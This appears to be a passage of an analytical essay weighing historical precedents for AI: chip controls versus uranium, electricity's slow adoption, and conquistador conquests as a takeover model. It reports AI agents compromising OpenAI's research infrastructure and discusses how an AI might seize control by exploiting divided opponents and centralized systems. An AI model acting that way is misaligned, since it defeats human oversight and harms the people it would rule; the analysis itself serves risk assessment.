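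Chip controls can still delay a developer, and these figures can be used to estimate for how long. Suppose the controls leave a developer with a tenth of the computing power it needs to match today's best model. If its algorithms improve sixfold a year, it will reach that level in about 15 months, because log 10 ÷ log 6 is about 1.3 years. A developer with a hundredth of the computing power would need about 31 months. The delay could be longer if the developer can't keep up with new algorithms. Chip controls may make it harder to keep up, since Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

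The value of a delay depends on its purpose. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that nuclear weapons have a binary value, since even one old bomb changes a country's position, while the value of AI is continuous. Keeping a rival 15 months behind may therefore be worth a lot to a government that wants to stay ahead, but a government that wants to keep a dangerous capability away from terrorists gains only 15 months to prepare.

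Comparing chips to uranium also suits Americans who want to keep their lead in AI, because it makes withholding chips from a competitor sound like non-proliferation. They could test the comparison by asking whether they would still accept it if China made the chips and withheld them from American companies.

Uranium controls are thus a fair precedent for slowing down developers who can't make their own chips and for making the largest training runs visible, but a poor one for keeping a capability from a great power for decades. Chips would be more like uranium if algorithms improved more slowly.

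### What other technologies add

Vermeer, who wrote for RAND, compares nuclear technology with the internet, encryption and genetic engineering.

| Technology | Approach to control | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Governments restricted materials, tests and missiles | Far fewer nuclear powers than Kennedy feared |
| Internet | The US government funded research and left the standards to engineers | Rapid growth, but security problems that are hard to fix now |
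| Encryption | The United States restricted exports of strong products | Determined users got them anyway, and most controls ended soon after 1996 |
| Genetic engineering | Scientists paused some experiments while they agreed on rules | The pause of the 1970s held; in 2018 a scientist in China announced the first gene-edited babies |

These four cases can't provide a base rate, because Vermeer chose them for their differences and because influential people had proposed them as models for AI. They are still useful for testing explanations. For example, the encryption case is evidence against the idea that governments can control a technology if they consider it dangerous enough, which someone might conclude from the nuclear case alone. The US government considered strong encryption dangerous, classed it as a munition and restricted it for about two decades, but people could copy it because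 it is mathematics and software.

Those restrictions also did harm. American software companies lost sales, and engineers built deliberately weak "export-grade" options into their standards. In 2023, researchers were still finding the resulting flaws in radios that emergency services use. Hurried controls on AI models could leave similar lasting problems.

The obvious explanation, that control works when there is something physical to control, rests on a single failure, encryption. It is the only one of the four technologies for which Vermeer finds no controllable physical asset. Encryption also differed in two other ways, both of which apply to AI. Banks and online shops needed it, and American companies complained that foreign competitors did not face the same restrictions.

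Genetic engineering shows that control does not have to start with governments. In 1975 about 140 people, including a Soviet delegation, met at Asilomar in California and agreed on how research with recombinant DNA could safely resume. They were a small group with a narrow technical question, and most of them agreed about the risks. There was no such agreement when campaigners published a letter in 2023 calling for a pause in AI development, and Vermeer notes that even many of its signatories ignored it.

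Vermeer suggests choosing a governance model to suit the kind of AI. Nuclear governance may fit AI that is very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that governments can track. If AI is dangerous but cheap to build, genetic engineering may be a better guide, and encryption may be a warning. Kaplan's account implies that better algorithms can make an expensive capability cheap within a few years. The nuclear precedent may therefore apply to a new capability when it first appears and stop applying once ordinary companies can afford the training.

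### Results for the three claims

These verdicts are for December 2026.

| Claim | Mechanism | Decisive difference | Remaining support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals will reject control that locks in a lead | A country that expects to catch up loses by accepting a freeze | No country has a monopoly on AI, so a balanced bargain may be easier than in 1946 | Good as a warning about the order of steps; weak as a prediction that talks will fail |
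| An agency like the IAEA could inspect AI | Cheating requires physical material that inspectors can measure | No measurement shows how dangerous a model is | Moderate for counting chips and checking large training runs; none for certifying that a model is safe |
| Governments can control chips as they control uranium | Nobody can build the product without a scarce input | The computing power needed for a given capability keeps falling, and anyone can copy a released model | Moderate for delaying developers who lack their own chips; weak for lasting denial to a great power |

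A government that acts on one of these claims can make another harder to use. If the United States withholds chips to stay ahead of China and then proposes a treaty that freezes each side's computing power, China will have good reason to see the treaty as another Baruch Plan. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* would instead use control of the chip supply to strengthen an international inspection agency. That is closer to the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offered countries civilian nuclear technology if they gave up the bomb and let inspectors in. China would accept such a bargain only if it wanted American chips more than it minded the inspectors, and it will want them less as its own chips improve.

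## Checking electricity and colonial conquest as precedents for AI's effects

People use nuclear history mainly to argue about how governments could control AI. They use electricity and the conquest of the Americas to argue about how AI will affect society, and these two precedents seem to support opposite conclusions. If AI is like electricity, countries will have decades to adapt, but if it is like the conquistadors, a small force with a modest lead could take over before everyone else understands what they are facing.

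### Why factories gained so little from electricity at first

Companies opened power stations in London and New York in the early 1880s, yet in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power driving machinery in American factories. Manufacturing productivity did not begin to grow rapidly until the 1920s. The economic historian Paul David explained the delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), when economists were puzzled that computers had raised productivity so little.

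A steam-powered factory had one big engine that turned overhead shafts, and belts carried the power to each machine. At first, owners who bought an electric motor usually used it to turn the same shafts, which saved some fuel and changed little else. The larger gain came from giving every machine its own motor. An owner could then arrange the machines in the order the work required, stop one without stopping the others, and put up a cheap single-storey building with no shafts to support. But hardly anyone would scrap a working factory to do this, and engineers needed years to learn how to design the new factories. David linked about half of the speed-up in manufacturing productivity growth in the 1920s to the spread of these motors.

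Arvind Narayanan gave much the same account in an interview with O'Reilly. *AI as Normal Technology*, the essay he wrote with Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes four stages that a technology passes through. The AI examples below are Narayanan's, and the middle column fits David's history to them.

| Stage | Electricity | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Generators and motors | Large language models |
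| Product | A motor strong enough to run a factory | A code editor with AI built in |
| Early adoption | Owners replace the steam engine and keep the shafts | Individuals make simple apps |
| Adaptation | Owners redesign the factory | Software that adapts itself closely to each user |

The gains arrive slowly because most of them come from reorganisation, which takes time. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) conclude that AI's effects will be gradual even if its capabilities advance rapidly. They add that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it, so society has many chances to shape both. When asked what 2027 would look like, they said it would be pretty much like 2025.

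Electricity is only one case, and economists remember it partly because it was so slow. Later technologies have raised productivity sooner. The IMF (2025) describes the productivity gains from computing as unprecedented in speed and size compared with the early impact of steam. Electricity is therefore a reason to expect a delay, but not a reason to expect one of forty years.

### What AI changes about the delay

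Electricity needed wires, while AI reaches people through phones and computers they already own. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this but reply that people with access to AI don't necessarily use it. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. In surveys of American doctors, the share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. Fast access therefore shortens the part of the delay that mattered least in David's account.

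A more serious difference is that AI can do some of the reorganising, which electric motors could not. An AI agent can read an insurer's procedures, write the software to connect its databases, and draft instructions for the staff. Suppose the insurer would need ten years to reorganise: four to build the software, three to retrain people, and three to renegotiate contracts and satisfy regulators. If AI made the software work ten times faster and halved the retraining time, the total would fall to 0.4 + 1.5 + 3, or 4.9 years. That would be a big change, but three of those years would still go on contracts and regulators, which AI can't settle by itself. Narayanan and Kapoor's own example is American air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology although the drawbacks are obvious.

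AI can also do research, including research on AI. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, ask whether generative AI is a light bulb, a dynamo or a microscope. A light bulb raises productivity growth only until everyone has one. A dynamo raises growth for longer because people keep finding new uses for it, and a microscope does so because it helps people make discoveries. Electricity was a dynamo in this sense, but it did little to improve electrical technology itself. If AI turns out to speed up AI research, the technology will keep changing as companies adopt it. Firms might then reorganise faster because the tools are better, or delay because whatever they build will be out of date within a year.

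### The forecast against the evidence of 2026

If AI follows the precedent of electricity, many people will try it but few will depend on it, and national productivity will hardly move until firms reorganise. So far the first part holds up well. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, 62% of Americans used generative AI in May 2026, but only a quarter of those users, or about 16% of everyone surveyed, did so every day. Senior executives in seven countries expected adoption to grow slowly, with a net 4% of firms expecting to go from using no AI to using some within three years.

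Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* finds that people are adopting AI faster than most technologies in history, which looks like the opposite conclusion. This is true of household use, the measure it uses to compare AI with technologies such as electricity. But these figures don't measure how many workplaces have been redesigned. A household with one electric lamp counted as electrified, just as someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe once a week counts as an AI user.

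The national productivity figures fit the precedent too. Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that most firms used AI lightly or not at all and that its effect on national productivity was still small. They thought the recent pickup in productivity growth had causes that predate generative AI. There are signs of a larger effect in places. FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) shows productivity in the information sector, which includes software publishing, growing much faster than usual and much faster than in the economy as a whole. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) finds that executives increasingly mention AI when they tell investors about productivity, though they have an obvious incentive to do so.

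These findings are compatible. The information sector produces roughly a twentieth of American output, so if AI added six percentage points to its productivity growth, the national rate would rise by only about 0.3 points. We would expect this pattern from David's history, with gains appearing first in the businesses that find it easiest to change.

However, most people who expect AI to transform the economy suddenly would have predicted the same thing for 2026. Suppose someone in 2022 thought a slow transformation and a sudden one around 2030 were equally likely. A small effect on productivity by 2026 was nearly certain if the change was going to be slow (say 95%), but still likely if it was going to be sudden (say 70%). Seeing that small effect should raise their confidence in the slow view from 50% to only about 58%, so four years of data are a weak test of the precedent. A better test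 would be whether new firms built around AI overtake established ones within a few years in lightly regulated industries such as software.

### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

In November 2026, the evaluation organisation METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), which many readers took as a sign of sudden change. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, before further training teaches it to follow instructions and solve problems. The analysis used OpenAI's figures for 13 models, measured on text from the company's own code. The logarithm of perplexity, a standard way of stating this loss, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, or 7.1 times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity itself went from falling about 2% a year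 to about 14%.

The break in the curve doesn't show that AI caused it. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research all at once, which would produce the same break. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the curve's shape is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, but points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss, although GPT-5.2 came almost three years later and was clearly better to anyone who used both. The improvement came from later stages of training, which loss does not capture, as Kaplan (2026) also notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

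Broader indices of capability show no matching break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers hypothesize that this is because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

There is more direct evidence that AI is speeding up research, though outsiders can check little of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the assessment to mean that AI labour has already about doubled the speed of progress. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* doubts this. On one capability index, OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's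 did the same in late 2025. Nobody credited AI agents with OpenAI's speedup, because agents weren't good enough then. Anthropic's may just have come from the same advance a year later.

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August its research staff were getting 3.1 workdays of effort from AI agents for every workday of human labour. But more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed a person to intervene at least once, and agents did very little of the high-level planning.

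Bottlenecks explain why so much machine effort may yield only a modest speed-up. If coding and running experiments take up half of research time and agents make that half ten times faster, the whole job takes 0.5 + 0.05, or 55%, of the original time, which is 1.8 times as fast. Even agents that worked instantly would only double the pace unless they could also do some of the other half. Anthropic's staff merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI, and in METR's *Notes* Thomas Kwa infers from this that coding agents alone plausibly make its researchers more than twice as productive. That is a lower bound, so it doesn't show how far the gain falls short of eightfold. David's point that a new source of power achieves less than its horsepower suggests while the rest of the process stays the same probably applies inside the laboratory too. But an AI laboratory can reorganise in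 months and doesn't have to wait for an old factory to wear out.

### How much of the electricity precedent survives

Faster progress in AI does not refute Narayanan and Kapoor. They said in advance that no breakthrough should make anyone doubt their thesis, because the obstacles lie outside the technology. Designing a drug faster, for example, doesn't shorten the years it takes to see whether patients survive. They also call their framework a prescription as much as a prediction, which is their best reply to the point that AI could do the reorganising. A hospital that could let an AI system redesign its wards overnight could also refuse, or be required by law to refuse, so some of the delay exists because people want it.

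No breakthrough can count against their thesis, so it needs another test, and they give one in a footnote. They say they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones still. In the same article, they judged the field to be nowhere close to this. A year later, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern" and was making strong progress towards an automated researcher by March 2028. People still direct the work, so the condition hasn't been met, but the field is no longer "nowhere close" to meeting it.

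*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that Narayanan and Kapoor go from "impacts arrive gradually" to "AI is continuous with past technologies", when something could arrive gradually at first and still be unlike anything before it. This leap matters most for the claim about risk. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it shut down part of its training system. Nobody had deployed those agents to the public. A dynamo being tested could electrocute an engineer, but it couldn't break into the building's records. When AI systems act on their own, some of the danger comes before the stages of adoption that took so long for electricity.

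The electricity precedent is still a good reason to expect AI's economic effects to lag behind its capabilities, probably by years and possibly by less than the decades electricity took. But it provides almost no evidence that dangerous behaviour will appear only after widespread adoption.

### Conquest by small expeditions

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who later helped write the scenario *AI 2027*, cited the conquistadors to argue that an AI system could take over the world without first becoming more powerful than everyone else combined. Some people he respected held the more reassuring view that it couldn't.

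Hernán Cortés took six hundred men, sixteen horses and ten cannon to Mexico in 1519, according to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest in the New World*. Two years later he held the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro and 168 men captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa, who, according to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires*, had an army of about forty thousand nearby. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand European soldiers, took Goa, Malacca and Hormuz for Portugal, which gave it a hold on much of the Indian Ocean's trade.

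In Kokotajlo's account, the Spanish and Portuguese won through a moderate lead in technology, together with better strategy and diplomacy, which they owed to experience. They had spent decades seizing islands and ports, while their opponents had never dealt with anything similar. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had trained them, given them all his equipment and left. He concludes that an AI system might need only the kind of edge Cortés had over his opponents, and wouldn't need godlike technology or irresistible powers of persuasion.

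One sound case would establish this claim, because it is about what can happen. The critics therefore have to show that none of the cases is sound, or that AI lacks the features those cases depended on.

### Disease, allies and horses

Matthew Barnett, who dislikes most AI analogies, made the objection that drew the most discussion. He argued that Old World diseases destroyed these societies and that strategy and technology had little to do with it. Smallpox did reach Tenochtitlan before Cortés took it, and Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* says it killed thousands and left the Aztec army much weaker. In Peru, an epidemic may have killed Atahualpa's father and so set off the civil war that Pizarro exploited.

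Kokotajlo replied that disease did not help Albuquerque, because people around the Indian Ocean had lived with the same infections for centuries. He added that even if disease cut an empire's strength by 90%, a force outnumbered 10,000 to one would still be outnumbered 1,000 to one. Barnett answered that a society that loses 90% of its people keeps less than a tenth of its power, because its chain of command collapses. He also said that Albuquerque took trading ports rather than civilisations.

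Barnett makes a good point about collapse, but the timing limits how much it explains. The population of Mexico fell by something like 90% over about a century, while Cortés's conquest took two years. The city he besieged in 1521 had many dead and a new ruler, but still held out for almost three months. Kokotajlo at first added a caveat that such conquests happen "in times of chaos & disruption", then withdrew it after reading three histories of the period. The caveat seems worth keeping because both American empires were in crisis when they fell, and the one conquest without an epidemic was also the most modest.

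Local allies change the argument more than disease does. In June 1520 the Aztecs drove Cortés out of Tenochtitlan and killed hundreds of his men. He survived because the Tlaxcalans, old enemies of the Aztecs, took him in. He returned with about 900 Spaniards and tens of thousands of local troops. If the local troops numbered 75,000, the Spaniards made up little more than 1% of the army. So the precedent is a few hundred outsiders taking the lead of a large revolt and ending up as rulers, rather than 600 men beating an empire by themselves.

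Kokotajlo accepts this and thinks it makes the precedent more relevant. He suggests picturing a conflict between people with AI advisers and people without them that ends with the advisers in charge, which is easier to imagine than robots fighting humanity. The Tlaxcalans had good reasons to ally with the Spanish and could not have known where the alliance would lead.

The premise that the conquerors had only a modest advantage is weaker. The Macmillan textbook lists firepower and horses among the causes of the Spanish victory, along with boldness and the divisions within both empires. At Cajamarca, where Pizarro seized Atahualpa, the Spaniards killed thousands of mostly unarmed people and lost nobody. Infantry who had never seen a horse did not know how to stop a cavalry charge. If the real advantage was large, the American cases show only what a small force can do with a large lead. Apart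 from their ships and naval guns, the Portuguese had a smaller lead over their opponents, but they also conquered much less.

### The expeditions that failed

Kokotajlo anticipated the charge of cherry-picking. When he began writing, he knew about Cortés and Pizarro but had not heard of Albuquerque. He predicted that there would be similar stories from the same period, and found one. That deserves some credit, because if the first two conquests had been coincidences, they would not have helped him predict a third. But he was looking for another success, and it is hard to avoid selecting on the outcome without also looking for failures, some of which are easy to find.

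| Expedition | Result |
|---|---|
| Albuquerque at Aden, 1513 | The attack on the port failed |
| Hernández de Córdoba in Yucatán, 1517 | Maya fighters drove the Spaniards off, and he died of his wounds |
| Narváez in Florida, 1528 | About 300 men marched inland, and four survived |
| De Soto in North America, 1539–43 | About half the force died, de Soto included, and nothing was conquered |

These four cases are no fairer a sample than Kokotajlo's three, so the seven together don't give a reliable success rate, but they are useful for testing his explanation. Hernando de Soto had fought beside Pizarro in Peru, and he took more men to Florida than Pizarro had at Cajamarca. He had horses, steel and experience, and he used Pizarro's method of taking rulers hostage. But no chief he captured ruled more than a small part of the region.

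Technology and cunning were therefore not enough. The conquerors won quickly where an empire already collected tribute and was ruled from a centre, so whoever held the centre gained control of the rest. The Maya had no single ruler, and their last independent kingdom held out until 1697. This reading also rests on a handful of cases, but it fits both the failures and the successes.

For AI, the conquest comparison shifts attention from how clever a system is to what it could seize. A country that runs its power grid, payments and army through a few connected systems is something like the Inca empire, where capturing Atahualpa gave Pizarro power over a centralized state. A country with separate systems and people who can work without them is more like Florida, which had no single ruler to capture.

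### Who corresponds to the conquerors

The argument compares AI systems to the conquistadors, but several of the conquistadors' advantages have no clear counterpart. Cortés had a base his enemies could not reach. Ships brought him men and gunpowder from the Caribbean, and no Aztec fleet could threaten Spain. An AI system runs in data centres that are in somebody's territory and depend on people for electricity, repairs and new chips. It might make up for this by copying itself to many places, which no expedition could do.

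Small forces won these wars, but states held on to the gains. According to World History Encyclopedia, more systematic local government and permanent settlement had replaced the conquistadors by the middle of the century. An AI system acting alone would not have a state like Spain to help it keep its gains.

AI has an advantage in knowledge that Cortés lacked. He knew almost nothing about Mexico when he landed, whereas a language model has learned from a large share of what people have written, including the history of these conquests. But the Aztecs had no warning and no chance to study conquistadors in captivity, while people today have been discussing the danger of AI for years and can study AI systems before relying on them.

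The analogy is weakest on motive. Cortés already wanted gold, land and rank, so his conquest is evidence about whether a small force could succeed, not about whether an AI system would try. Evidence on that has to come from studying AI systems. This problem doesn't arise if the conquerors are compared to a company's leaders or a group of officers who use AI to seize power, because people with such ambitions are common in history. The precedent is therefore stronger for that danger than for a takeover by AI systems themselves, which Kokotajlo mainly had in mind.

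The colonial conquests are still a useful precedent because they show that a group can come to rule its opponents without being stronger than all of them together, by using their quarrels and institutions against them. We can't tell from the conquests how likely this is with AI or how large a lead it would take.

### Using opposed precedents together

Electricity is a precedent for how quickly people benefit from a tool they choose to adopt, while conquest is a precedent for what an opponent with its own aims can do to people who haven't chosen it. Because these are separate questions, it would be a mistake to predict AI's effects by picking a midpoint between the two. AI could take fifteen years to raise national productivity by a tenth and still help a small group seize a government in the fifth year.

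The two accounts conflict on one point, whether AI must spread widely before it can do great harm. Narayanan and Kapoor's account implies that it must, while Kokotajlo's implies that a foothold may be enough. Which is right depends on whether AI systems can effectively pursue either the aims of a few people or aims that nobody gave them. Neither the history of factories nor the history of Mexico can settle that, but a reader who considered only electricity might never notice that using it as a precedent assumes an answer.

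*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) deliberately uses conflicting precedents and proposes tests for whether AI is still following the pattern of earlier technologies. The results for 2026 are mixed. One test is whether simple trends still predict performance, and the break in OpenAI's loss curve, if real, is evidence that they do not. Another is whether AI systems improve themselves without human oversight, and so far people still direct the research. A third is whether labour markets adapt within years or break down within months, and Carollo and colleagues found only small and mixed effects on jobs. These tests are more informative than asking which precedent AI resembles, because each result could change next year.

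Makrehchi also shows that a list of reassuring precedents can easily include an alarming one. The paper says that history offers no true singularities, only rapid changes that institutions eventually absorbed, and it counts the exchange of people, crops and diseases after 1492 among those changes. States and markets did absorb that exchange, but they were mostly not the states that had governed the Americas before 1492.

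Slow reorganisation also shaped both histories. By 1536 Inca commanders in Peru had learned to trap Spanish cavalry in mountain passes, where horses were of little use, and they destroyed several columns that way. But the Spaniards already held Cuzco and had reinforcements and local allies. Slow institutional change is good news for someone worried about lost jobs but bad news for someone worried about an attack, because a hospital that needs ten years to reorganise its records around AI may need just as long to reorganise its defences.
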